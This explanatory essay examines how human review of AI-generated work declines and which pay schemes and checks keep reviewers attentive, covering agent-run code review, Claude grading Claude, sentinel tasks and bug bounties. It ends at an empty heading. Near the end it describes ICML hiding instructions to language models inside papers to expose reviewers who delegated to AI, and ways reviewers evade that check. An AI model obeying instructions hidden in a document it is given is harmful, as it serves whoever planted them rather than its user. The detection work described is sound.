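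OpenAI says that its coding agent, Codex, reviews every internal pull request. On one of its teams, human review is optional and agents do almost all the reviewing. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that this team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had Codex write an internal product of about a million lines and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months.

The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. Background agents now look for such code and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute before they merge automatically. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can examine, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He says the same policy would be irresponsible where output is low, and that the team doesn't yet know how coherent the code will remain over several years.

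His argument depends on a small *L*. The product was a test version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI, and the team could correct most mistakes with another pull request. Producing more code doesn't make each error less harmful, so high output would not justify the same policy for software that controls payments or medical equipment.

The habit of not reading code may extend beyond that team. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, saying he barely looks at raw code now and that researchers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". This is one person's account, but if he is right about his colleagues, some people who approve AI-written code know it mainly through another AI system's description.

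Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, so they have a commercial reason to present automated review as a success. Security firms have an interest in the opposite message, but neither side disputes that human review has declined. In IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*, Darren Meyer of the security firm Checkmarx attributes the decline to pressure from the market, managers and investors to ship faster. He recommends combining AI, traditional security tools and qualified people.

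### Security reviews and ratings of AI output

Anthropic has also automated part of its project security reviews, in which security staff examine the design of a planned product for weaknesses before any code exists. Clinton's team built a tool in which Claude reads the design document, identifies possible vulnerabilities and suggests remedies. He says it saved most of the application security team's time. Once the team trusted Claude's risk assessments, it let product teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the risk low enough.

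For those projects, the people who now give the approval want the product to launch. Any remaining independence comes from Claude's rating, and a project that Claude wrongly rates as low-risk may never reach the security staff. Clinton reports no error rate for these ratings. He argues that the review matters less now because engineers can build a prototype in hours, so a problem found later no longer wastes months of work. Later checks, such as automated code review and testing before release, might also catch some of what the first review missed.

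AI developers also pay outside experts to judge how well their models perform. Anthropic now gives some of this work to Claude. The company's claim that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026 relies on a Claude judge, which counts a session as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction.

In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time. Anthropic cautions that it chose moments when the human decision had room for improvement, so the result isn't a fair comparison of people and models. The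 test also used a Claude model to grade other Claude models, and any blind spots they share could raise the score.

These tests show that a machine can make judgements a developer might have paid experts to make, but not that any expert lost work as a result. People who still do this work for AI developers face other pressures, such as the cuts to Victoria's time allowance and the dismissals for secretly using AI. If Catalini and colleagues are right that reviewers' corrections help to automate their own field, these raters are especially exposed to automation because their judgements go directly to companies that build AI systems.

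### Open replacement or nominal review

Lopopolo's team is a clear case of open replacement, since its rules don't require anyone to review a change. Another is the code that Claude approves at Anthropic, apart from the sample that people check. The low-risk security reviews are also open replacement, although a product team's signature could make them look like human review to outsiders.

The company that He and colleagues studied both openly replaced human reviewers and let some human review become nominal. It introduced automatic approval late in the study, which probably explains some of the roughly 99 in every 310 pull requests that no person reviewed. Nominal review is most likely among the 146 silent approvals. These nearly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half and each reviewer had little extra time, so reviewers probably examined each one less closely than before.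 Still, some careful reviewers may have stayed silent because an AI reviewer had already raised the problems, and the records don't show which approvals were careful.

Hidden delegation would be even harder to detect. The study counts a review as automated if it comes from a known bot or matches a known tool's template. If an engineer asked an AI system to read a change and posted its findings in her own words, the study would count her review as human and substantive. The 21% of pull requests with a human comment may therefore overstate how much code people were still examining.

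Many of the open-source cases fit neither description well. In the projects that Gao and colleagues studied, the pull requests that received no feedback were merged without any visible check by a second person. Nobody gave them an empty approval, and nobody seems to have decided to replace people with machines.

None of this required anyone to lose a job. At the company with the doubled target, the number of people reviewing grew by half while human review covered a shrinking share of the work. Engineers there review code as one part of a salaried job, so payroll records would show no change. An insurer that employs people only to check claims would find it harder to automate the work unnoticed, because it would eventually have to dismiss them or keep paying them to click through claims they no longer check.

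The insurer would also have less excuse for copying Lopopolo's policy. A software team can undo a bad change within minutes of noticing it, and users will often notice it too. If the insurer refuses a valid claim, the claimant may never learn that the decision was wrong.

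## Why does paying reviewers for accuracy stop working as AI improves?

An insurer that keeps its human reviewers has to give them a reason to look for errors as those errors become rare. The natural way is to pay for accuracy, with a bonus for each claim that turns out to be correct. Bastani and Cachon argued in 2025 that such a bonus leads to less checking as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything collects almost the whole bonus, so careful reading adds very little to the reviewer's pay.

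### The price of half effort

Suppose the insurer pays a bonus *R* for each correct claim. To keep the algebra simple, let the detection rate equal the reviewer's effort, *q*(*e*) = *e*, so that half effort finds half the errors. Let effort cost her *e*²/2, so that each extra bit of attention is more tiring than the last. The chance that a finished claim is still wrong is then *p* × (1 − *e*). What she can expect from each claim, after subtracting her effort, is

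*R* × [1 − *p* × (1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises her expected bonus at the rate *R* × *p* and raises her effort cost at the rate *e*. She stops where the two are equal (or at full effort, *e* = 1, if she gets there first):

*e* = *R* × *p*.

The error rate appears here because her effort changes her pay only on claims that the AI got wrong. To keep her at half effort, the insurer must set *R* at 0.5 ÷ *p*. The dollar figures in the table are based on the assumption that she would accept $10 for half effort on one claim, which makes each unit of *R* worth $80.

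| Error rate (*p*) | Bonus per correct claim (*R*) | Bonus in dollars | Average bonus if she checks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | $400 | $360 |
| 1% | 50 | $4,000 | $3,960 |
| 0.1% | 500 | $40,000 | $39,960 |

In every row, half effort raises her expected bonus by $20 and costs her $10 of effort. The rest of the money rewards her for answers the AI got right without her.

No insurer would pay $40,000 for $10 worth of attention. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon expect rational managers to delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Managers might do any of these even where a person and an AI together would do best.

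The paradox is weaker when the AI fails in predictable places. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims (1%) are wrong, and 8 of those errors fall among 50 claims that the insurer can identify in advance. The error rate among those 50 is 16%, so a bonus of $250 per correct claim is enough for half effort, compared with $4,000 if the errors could be anywhere. The insurer leaves the other 950 claims unchecked and accepts their 2 errors. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* uses different reasoning to reach a similar policy, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the uncertain ones.

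### Cleverer accuracy bonuses

A flat bonus per correct item is a crude scheme, and an employer might hope to do better with a more elaborate one. Yin and colleagues prove two limits on how much better. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct items, and the reviewer values every dollar equally, then keeping her above any given level of effort requires expected pay of at least

*C* ÷ *p*,

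where *C* is a constant that depends on the effort wanted. For any other rule that pays more when more items are correct, the minimum for the same reviewer is a constant times log(1/*p*). It rises faster if extra money matters less to her the more she has.

Both minimums grow without limit as *p* approaches zero, but when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold while log(1/*p*) only triples. The theorem for general rules therefore leaves open whether a clever scheme could be affordable at any error rate an insurer is likely to see.

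The theorems cover most of the usual methods of quality control. Random spot checks let the employer inspect fewer items, but a reviewer who copies the AI will pass nearly all the checks. Test questions with known answers fail for the same reason if the AI helps with them as usual. Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks as a remedy, which differ because the AI's answer is deliberately wrong. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other is no better, since two people who both accept the AI's answer will agree even when it is wrong.

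The theorems don't cover a payment for each error found, because such a payment depends on whether the AI was wrong and not just on whether the finished item is right. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reward of $40,000 per error would also produce half effort, at an average cost of only $20 per claim. But the reviewer would collect it only about once in 2,000 claims, and she would be strongly tempted to present a debatable decision as an error.

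The proofs assume that the reviewer sees the AI's answer before giving her own, that she knows the pay rule, the error rate and how much her effort improves her chances, and that she cares only about money and effort. They also assume that all her tasks are alike, so she has no reason to concentrate on the suspicious ones.

They also assume that her pay can never fall below zero, and this matters a great deal. If the insurer could fine her $40,000 for each error she missed, she would again choose half effort at an error rate of 0.1%. A fee of $30 per claim would cover her $10 of effort and an average of $20 in fines. But a single fine would equal her fees from more than 1,300 claims, and few employees could pay it.

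The proof of the general theorem also requires one pay rule to keep the reviewer working at every possible error rate, but an insurer that knows its error rate can design a rule for that rate alone. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus of about $66,000 for reviewing 1,000 claims without missing an error would keep her at half effort and cost about $40 per claim on average. She would lose the whole bonus if she missed one error, which has much the same effect as a fine without pushing her pay below zero.

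This scheme requires the insurer to find out whether any of the 1,000 claims was wrong, which takes a check more reliable than the reviewer's. A reviewer who made the effort would still lose the bonus 39% of the time, while one who approved everything would win it 37% of the time. If the error rate fell to 0.01%, the run would have to grow to about 10,000 claims to keep the cost per claim the same. Pay based on accuracy can still motivate a reviewer at low error rates, but only if her income depends largely on chance.

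### Adding a machine reviewer

Putting a machine reviewer before the human one lowers *p* and so makes this problem worse. In the earlier example, the machine cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.8%, which raises the bonus needed for half effort from $2,000 to $5,000 per correct claim.

An insurer that leaves the bonus unchanged may even end up with more errors than before. Suppose it pays $3,200 per correct claim, and the reviewer's effort is 0.8 at a 2% error rate. She misses 4 of the 20 errors in 1,000 claims. After the insurer adds the machine, only 8 errors reach her, but her effort falls to 0.32 and she misses 5.4 of them. In this model, adding the machine increases the number of missed errors only if she previously found more than about 71% of the errors. A less diligent reviewer would also reduce her effort, but fewer errors would get through than before.

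Fahn and Li, economists at the University of Hong Kong, describe the same reaction in an essay on managing AI. They cite evidence that people examine work less closely after an algorithm has checked it, because they see less to gain from checking it again.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Before Bastani and Cachon published their model, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, had tested whether better AI makes people try less. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. The applicants' details came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested their mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right.

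He assigned the recruiters at random to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, which were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. Those with AI knew how accurate their system was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications, with feedback, and the main results come from the other 32. They earned their usual hourly rate, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table's figure for each system is the average for recruiters without AI plus that system's estimated effect.

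| AI system | Correct decisions | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 | – |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30.2 | 53% |
| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 18.8 | 74% |
| Over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 18.8 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate system spent far longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate system, and did at least as well despite the worse tool. Dell'Acqua's explanation is close to the contracting paradox. In his model, a person makes the effort to find the right answer only when the AI leaves her in enough doubt, so a more precise AI can lead to worse decisions.

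The evidence that decisions got worse is weak. The gap of one percentage point between the two groups could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, the group with the worse AI did better by about 0.2 points, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", but that description fits the results on time recruiters spent much better than those on accuracy.

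Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the two systems in slightly different words as well as with different percentages, so it isn't clear which difference the recruiters were reacting to. He also points out that if recruiters using the better system had stopped paying attention and accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of about 74%.

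The experiment also varied the quality of the AI but not the size of the bonus, so it can't show how much money would have restored the recruiters' effort. Later experiments did vary the bonus. *Human-AI Complementarity* found no overall gain from an accuracy bonus, but on questions the AI got wrong, raters working without its help were right 67.1% of the time with a bonus and 61.4% without one. These questions were also harder for people, so the bonus seems to have made raters try somewhat harder where effort was useful. But those raters weren't looking at the AI's answers, so we can infer little from the result about whether a bonus makes people check them.

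*When Thinking Pays Off* tested two bonuses meant to make people engage with tasks they did with AI advice. On tasks where people did better than the AI, their reliance on it fell from 22% to 15% with a flat bonus, and to 13% with a targeted bonus that depended on how much a human contribution was worth. But reliance also fell on tasks where the AI did better, from 73% to 30% with the flat bonus and 52% with the targeted one. Under the flat bonus, people put much of their extra effort into overruling good advice. Only the targeted bonus improved overall performance.

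### When careless work becomes easier

The contracting paradox comes from AI's falling error rate. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) give a separate reason why motivating people might become more expensive. They assume that AI makes all work easier but helps most with merely acceptable work. An employer then has to pay more to make careful work worth the extra effort.

Suppose careful work always produces a result worth $100 to a firm, and careless work produces it 80% of the time. Careful work costs the worker $10 of effort and careless work costs $6. If the firm pays only for success, working carefully raises her chance of being paid by 20 percentage points. She will work carefully only if that is worth the extra $4 of effort, so the wage must be at least $20.

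Now AI cuts the effort cost of careful work to $9 and of careless work to $3. The gap between them has grown to $6, so the wage needed to get careful work rises to $30, even though that work has become easier. The firm would earn $70 from careful work, down from $80. If the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the firm instead pays her a flat $3, accepts careless work and earns $77 on average. She loses the $10 she used to earn beyond the cost of her effort, and the firm earns $3 less than it did before AI. Fahn and colleagues call this a move from good jobs to bad jobs.

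The studies they cite for the uneven effect of AI mostly concern writing and customer support, but the assumption seems at least as plausible for reviewing, where approving an AI-drafted decision takes a second and reading it properly may take as long as ever. Their result, like that of Yin and colleagues, also depends on the worker's pay never falling below zero.

Workers can benefit from the same problem if the employer keeps paying. In a related model from *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025), better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so firms must pay her more to stop her shirking. Colliard and Zhao conclude that AI can raise both the demand for finance workers and how much they earn beyond what compensates them for their effort. An insurer that insisted on careful human review might similarly pay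 each reviewer more, while employing fewer of them.

### Reviewers who differ slightly

In all of these models, workers are equally good at checking. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) let that ability vary. Their worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result, redoing the task if she finds an error. She weighs her chance of success against the effort of each option. Her employer places its own values on success and failure.

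In the paper's model, a tiny difference in checking ability can completely change what a worker does. In its main illustration, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and an unaided worker at 75%. Under the paper's formulas, a worker who scores 0.8 out of 1 for efficiency does every task herself if her checking ability is 0.35. At 0.36, she hands every task to the AI, checks the results and catches about 35% of its errors. The jump occurs because her gain or loss from delegating is proportional to the number of tasks she delegates, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too.

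Reviewers can hand their work to AI, as the contractors who secretly used it did. Under the model, two reviewers with almost the same skill and the same bonus could therefore behave very differently, one judging every item herself and the other passing everything to AI. A bonus that works in a trial with a few reviewers might fail with others who seem just like them. A small improvement in the AI could also change a reviewer's behaviour suddenly, with little warning in her earlier work.

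Real reviewers probably change more gradually than this. Someone who is unsure whether delegating is worthwhile may delegate the dull items and keep the interesting ones.

### Pride, professional norms and blame

Many reviewers would read carefully without a bonus, out of pride, professional duty or fear of blame. Knowledge at Wharton says that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but gives no data. Fahn and colleagues include intrinsic motivation only as one possible source of the minimum effort a worker makes without incentives. In the bonus model, these motives have quite different effects as errors become rare.

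Suppose the reviewer takes pride in reading carefully, whether or not she finds anything. If that pride sustains an effort of 0.3 without a bonus, it does so at every error rate, because it doesn't depend on the AI being wrong. But she gets the satisfaction of catching mistakes only when there are mistakes to catch, so that incentive weakens as the AI improves, at the same rate as the bonus.

Fear of blame also weakens as the error rate falls, but it can be far stronger than any bonus. Suppose a reviewer would lose her career over a missed error, and she values it at $400,000. If every missed error were traced to her, fear would keep her at full effort even at an error rate of 0.1%. If only one in twenty were traced, her effort would fall to 0.25. At that tracing rate, an error rate of 0.01% would leave her with almost no reason to make an effort. The employer doesn't have to pay for blame,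 but it works only where missed errors are discovered.

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study offer some evidence that people keep working when they have little financial reason to. Those whose AI was right more than 99% of the time could have earned almost the full bonus by accepting everything. They still spent 18.8 seconds on each application, not significantly less than recruiters without AI, and opened about as many of its parts. They also overruled the AI about 15% of the time, nearly always wrongly. Pride may explain this, but the recruiters were also paid by the hour, and as freelancers they had a reputation to protect.

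Radiologists behaved similarly in a large study that the economist Alex Moehring describes in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet those with access to it performed about the same on average as those without. They considered its predictions but gave their own judgement too much weight. They don't seem to have stopped thinking, although an AI that only beats most radiologists may still make enough errors to keep them alert.

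The engineers at the company that He and colleagues studied also kept up some careful review. When their workload doubled, they commented about as often as before, but whatever motivated those reviews did not extend to the additional work.

Norms and reputation have failed in other cases too. The ICML reviewers who secretly used language models had explicitly agreed not to. Fahn and Li describe how Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund part of the price of a 237-page government report, which contained apparent AI errors such as citations of papers that don't exist. The risk to a large consulting firm's reputation was not enough to make someone check the references.

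These cases can't show how much effort norms sustain on average, because only the failures make the news. How long reviewers must stay attentive may matter as much as the size of the bonus. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour, with applications that were new to them. A claims reviewer whose AI system makes one error in 1,000 decisions would need to stay as attentive for months while finding almost no errors, and none of these experiments tested anyone under those conditions.

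## Which payments and checks keep human reviewers reviewing?

An accuracy bonus gives a reviewer little reason to look for errors that rarely occur. An employer that wants her to keep looking has to pay for something other than correct results, or find another way to tell whether she looked. One proposal is to ensure that she always has errors to find.

### Sentinel tasks

A sentinel task is an item with a known error, placed among ordinary items to test whether the reviewer is checking. Yin and colleagues propose a scheme in which the employer randomly selects a share *ρ* of the items and makes the AI's answers to them wrong. The reviewer earns a bonus *b* for each of these errors she corrects. She knows the share and the bonus but not which items contain the planted errors, so she has to check the ordinary items too.

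Suppose, as before, that half effort finds half the errors and that effort costs her *e*²/2. Her average bonus per item is *ρ* × *b* × *e*. She raises her effort until a little more of it would cost her as much as it earns, which happens at

*e* = *ρ* × *b*.

This expression doesn't include the AI's error rate. If the employer plants errors in 5% of items and *b* is 10, she chooses half effort and earns an average of 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per item. One unit is worth $80 in the earlier bonus example, so the insurer pays $800 for each planted error she catches. If it plants 50 errors among 1,000 claims, she catches about 25 and earns $20,000 in bonuses, or $20 per claim. Her effort costs her $10 per claim, so her net gain is about $10 per claim.

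The insurer could instead plant errors in only 1% of claims and pay $4,000 for each one caught. It would have fewer claims to alter, at the same average cost. But the reviewer's income would depend on catching about five errors in 1,000 claims, and a reviewer who dislikes that much risk would try less hard.

Planted errors also let the insurer estimate her detection rate, so it can tell whether she is reporting fewer errors because she is tired or because the AI system has improved. If she catches 25 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 36% and 64%, and each month's results narrow the range. The estimate holds for real errors only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

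Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on two data-labelling problems: estimating approval of messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 election, and measuring how two properties of proteins are related. Their design combines planted errors with a rule for choosing which items to label. It cost about 80% less than the alternatives to reach the same precision on the survey data, and about 70% less on the protein data.

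Both tests used simulated workers instead of human reviewers. A program gave each worker the effort that the theory predicts, so the savings assume that people behave like the model. In a further simulation, workers put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, and the design still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. This makes the result more robust, but the simulations left out the possibility that reviewers get bored, resent being tested or share information with colleagues.

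### Planted errors that reviewers recognise

An employer can make a sentinel task by putting an error into a correct AI answer or by reusing a real AI mistake that a person later corrected. Altered answers are easy to produce in any quantity, but they may not look like the AI's usual mistakes. Real mistakes avoid this problem, but the employer needs a stock of them, and those collected from last year's AI system may no longer resemble the errors that this year's system makes.

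The reviewer's effort on an ordinary claim depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain a planted error. If she can partly distinguish planted claims from ordinary ones, and so puts that chance at 4% instead of 5%, her effort on ordinary claims falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can always distinguish them, she makes no effort on ordinary claims and still collects the bonuses. The insurer would then see an excellent detection rate even though she was catching none of the real errors.

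Yin and colleagues think this matters less where finding an error is much harder than fixing it, as in proofreading. A planted error that is unusually easy to correct still tests reviewers if they have to read closely to find it. Errors in amounts of money are harder to plant well. A careful reviewer may reasonably let it pass if the insurer changes an $8,000 repair estimate by $50, but anyone would notice a change to $80,000.

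A reviewer might also paste each claim into a better AI system and collect the bonus for whatever mistakes it finds. The insurer would then be paying her for a second machine review. The scheme doesn't account for this, because it assumes her laziest option is to submit the answer in front of her. Newer systems are especially likely to catch old mistakes, which they may no longer make themselves.

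Planting errors in live work is also risky. The insurer has to keep a reliable list of the planted errors and remove every one the reviewer misses before it reaches a claimant. If the list fails, the insurer could refuse a valid claim because of an error it planted. Similarly, a planted bug could get merged into software people are using. An employer can reduce the risk by planting errors in copies of finished cases, which can't trigger a payment or a software release, but the copies must look current or reviewers will recognise them.

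### A constant cost and a shrinking benefit

The table compares the average cost per claim of half effort under the two schemes. The last column shows how much harm an undetected error must do before the sentinel bonus pays for itself, excluding the cost of making the planted errors.

| AI error rate (*p*) | Accuracy bonus | Sentinel bonus | Smallest loss per error that justifies the sentinel bonus |
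|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $380 | $20 | $400 |
| 1% | $3,980 | $20 | $4,000 |
| 0.1% | $39,980 | $20 | $40,000 |

The scheme solves incentive collapse because $20 buys the same effort at every error rate. But the value of that effort to the insurer is *p* × *q* × *L*, which falls as *p* falls. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims a month at an error rate of 0.1%, half effort costs $20,000 a month and catches one real error every two months on average.

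An insurer that set the bonus to maximize its own profit would therefore cut it as the AI improved. If each undetected error costs $10,000, the most profitable level of reviewer effort in this model is about 0.63 at an error rate of 1%, and about 0.06 at 0.1%. Sentinel tasks make attentive review affordable for an employer that wants it, but they don't give employers a reason to want it. An employer that is satisfied with nominal review has some reason to avoid the scheme, because it would produce a record of how many errors its reviewers miss.

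### Bonuses that depend on the AI's confidence

A bonus can also cost less as the AI improves if the employer pays it only where a person is likely to help, as with the targeted bonus in *When Thinking Pays Off*. In the paper's model, a person no longer gains by accepting worse advice to save effort once the bonus for a correct independent answer equals the value she places on that effort divided by her chance of being right. If she values the effort at 3 pence and is right 75% of the time, a bonus of 4 pence is enough.

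The researchers recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images. Each person saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, then either accepted the answer or chose from a list of 16 possible objects. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. For the other two groups, the researchers moved some of that money into a bonus for answering independently. The maximum pay was the same in all three groups.

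| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for a correct independent answer | – | 3p | 6p, only where the AI was unsure |
| Images finished, on average | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to answer independently, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

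The last row is the paper's measure of gaming. A participant who had already seen the AI's answer could decline it, select the same answer from the list and collect the bonus. Some admitted to this, including one who wrote that when the AI backed up their own view, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment".

The measure probably overstates the gaming, because someone who honestly works out the answer will also match the AI whenever both are right. With a flat bonus, people answered independently far more often, including on images the AI had identified correctly, so honest matches would have increased too. But an employer couldn't tell honest matches from copied answers either, because they look identical in its records.

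Both bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's advice, but the gains in accuracy are much less certain. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally far too little to detect with 60 people in each group. The paper still reports this gain as highly significant, after a weighting procedure that seems to treat the results as if they came from a much larger sample. Accuracy rose more, by over seven percentage points, on images where people usually beat the AI, but that gain also needs a bigger trial to confirm it.

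People with the targeted bonus found the task more mentally demanding and finished fewer images. The paper suggests that this extra effort might protect skills that people lose when they rely passively on AI, but didn't test this. It also says the approach should suit work such as medical diagnosis and legal review, where organisations log each decision and eventually learn many of the outcomes. The approach would be harder to introduce for staff on fixed salaries.

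A targeted bonus costs the insurer less as the AI becomes unsure about fewer claims. But reviewers earn nothing extra for examining a claim on which the AI is confident and wrong. The scheme depends on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy, which the insurer can verify only by having people check some of the confident decisions too. It could plant its sentinel errors among those decisions.

### Test questions for annotators

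Companies that pay people to label data for AI systems often mix in questions whose answers they already know. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a contract that pays an annotator a basic wage, plus a bonus if her answers to these test questions meet a set standard. They conclude that the test questions should have answers that nearly everyone agrees on and should look like the rest of the work.

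Their theory also shows why adding test questions helps less when annotators adjust their behaviour to the test. If they never did, the risk of misjudging an annotator would shrink very quickly with each added question. But an annotator who knows the test is accurate can safely ease off until she is just above the pass mark, where small differences in luck decide whether she gets the bonus.

Ninety annotators judged which of two AI responses was better, and their work included two kinds of test question. The disguised questions were ordinary comparisons with a clear answer, while the obvious ones contained an instruction, such as to select the first option. Annotators who got all the disguised questions right did better on the rest of the work than those who missed any, and this gap was wider than the one for the obvious questions. So disguised questions are better at identifying careful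 annotators, but the comparison doesn't show that they make anyone more careful.

Many labelling tasks have no right answer because people legitimately prefer different things. For these tasks, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether an annotator's choices are consistent with one another. It also finds that a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality makes better use of the checks than a single bonus for passing. According to the rates the paper derives, increasing the checks from 25 to 100 cuts the employer's loss from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter of its earlier level with the rising bonus, but only to about 42% with the single bonus.

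In both papers, careless annotators answer at random. An annotator who secretly asks an AI system will instead give sensible and fairly consistent answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues pick their test questions by looking for comparisons on which another AI model is most certain, where a copied answer is most likely to pass. Such questions can catch people who click randomly, like the contractor who admitted to it, but they are a weak defence against hidden delegation. A question can catch delegation only if the AI gets it wrong, which makes it a sentinel task.

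### Paying for each error found

An employer could also drop the planted errors and pay reviewers only for finding real ones, but when errors are rare, a reviewer might go months without earning anything. To avoid this, the employer could pay a fee for checking plus a bonus for finding errors.

The ERROR programme pays reviewers to check scientific papers for errors. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, and his colleague Ruben Arslan launched it in February 2024, starting with psychology. They modelled it on bug bounties, in which technology companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their software, according to George Washington University's *European academics seeking investigators* (2024). According to a *Nature* report quoted in Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science*, reviewers earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for each paper they check, plus a bonus of up to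 2,500 francs if they find errors, with larger bonuses for errors that lead to a major correction or a retraction.

The fee pays reviewers for carefully reading a paper even if it is sound, so they have less reason to inflate a trivial mistake. It also makes the programme expensive. Science Surf gives the programme's funding as 250,000 francs over four years, and Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports a plan to review 100 papers in that time. If every reviewer earned the full fee, 150,000 francs would remain, enough for at most 60 of the largest bonuses.

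ERROR also depends on the authors whose work it checks. They must agree to take part, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, and reviewers need their data and code to examine a paper thoroughly. Elson argues that authors benefit because they can point to a public report showing that someone checked their work. But Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reported that two selected papers' authors had declined. If authors who suspect a problem are more likely to refuse, the programme will spend its money on the papers that least need checking.

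Open bug bounties let anyone submit a report and pay nothing for searches that find no bugs. This worked tolerably well when writing a plausible report took skill. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, started a bounty in April 2019 and closed it at the end of January 2026. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that the maintainers received seven submissions in one sixteen-hour period that month. They had previously threatened to ban anyone who submitted AI-written rubbish, but Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop* says that the threat did not stop such reports.

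The maintainers had to disprove each false report, while the people who sent it lost almost nothing. Suppose a bounty is worth $1,000, an AI-written report costs 50 cents to produce, and one in 500 turns out to be valid. Each report earns its sender $2 on average, so senders have reason to submit as many as possible. If a maintainer needs half an hour to deal with each one, the project spends 250 hours for every real flaw it learns about. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes a post by Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, saying that the false reports "take a serious mental toll". He also complained of people who twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability, a temptation that any payment per error creates.

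AI also helped curl find real flaws. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cites a report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted submissions that led to fixes. The project removed the reward but didn't ban AI, and TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that people could still submit flaws through GitHub without payment. A refundable deposit might have been another solution. In the example above, losing a $5 deposit for a false report would turn the sender's average gain of $1.50 into a loss, though the deposit would also deter some honest people who weren't sure they were right.

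An insurer that pays its own staff for finding errors would avoid the flood of reports, because it decides who may report. It would still need someone without a stake in the bonus to rule on disputed cases. Paying for each error also rewards errors found by machines. ERROR openly promotes error-detection tools, and curl paid the same for a good report whether a person or an AI system had found the flaw. Error bounties can keep people looking for mistakes, but people may do less of the looking as machines get better at it.

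### Catching hidden delegation

An employer that wants human judgement has to check whether it is getting it. The organisers of the ICML conference did this by hiding instructions to language models in the papers they sent out for review, where a human reader would not notice them. If a reviewer gave the file to a language model and submitted its output, the review would contain wording that the organisers could search for to identify who had broken the rule against using AI.

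The method resembles a sentinel task, except that a reviewer fails by obeying the planted material instead of overlooking it. It is also fairer than judging by style, because a human reviewer may write blandly and repetitively but is very unlikely to include a specific phrase that appears only in invisible text. An organisation can therefore penalise people on this evidence with more confidence than on the result of an AI detector.

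Hidden instructions in a paper catch only careless reviewers. A reviewer can avoid detection by putting the AI's criticisms in her own words, or by describing the paper to the model instead of uploading the file. Once people know about the method, they can search the file for hidden text, and some language models may flag or ignore the instructions. So the 398 reviewers ICML caught are a minimum, and the same method would probably catch fewer in another year.

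The insurer could put similar hidden instructions into its claim files, but it would first have to decide which uses of AI to forbid. If reviewers may use an AI system to summarise a long medical report, hidden text in that report will flag this permitted use as well as secret delegation of the review. A reviewer who is deterred from using AI may also approve the claim unread, and the method would miss this because it can only detect machine-written reviews.

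### Comprehension audits

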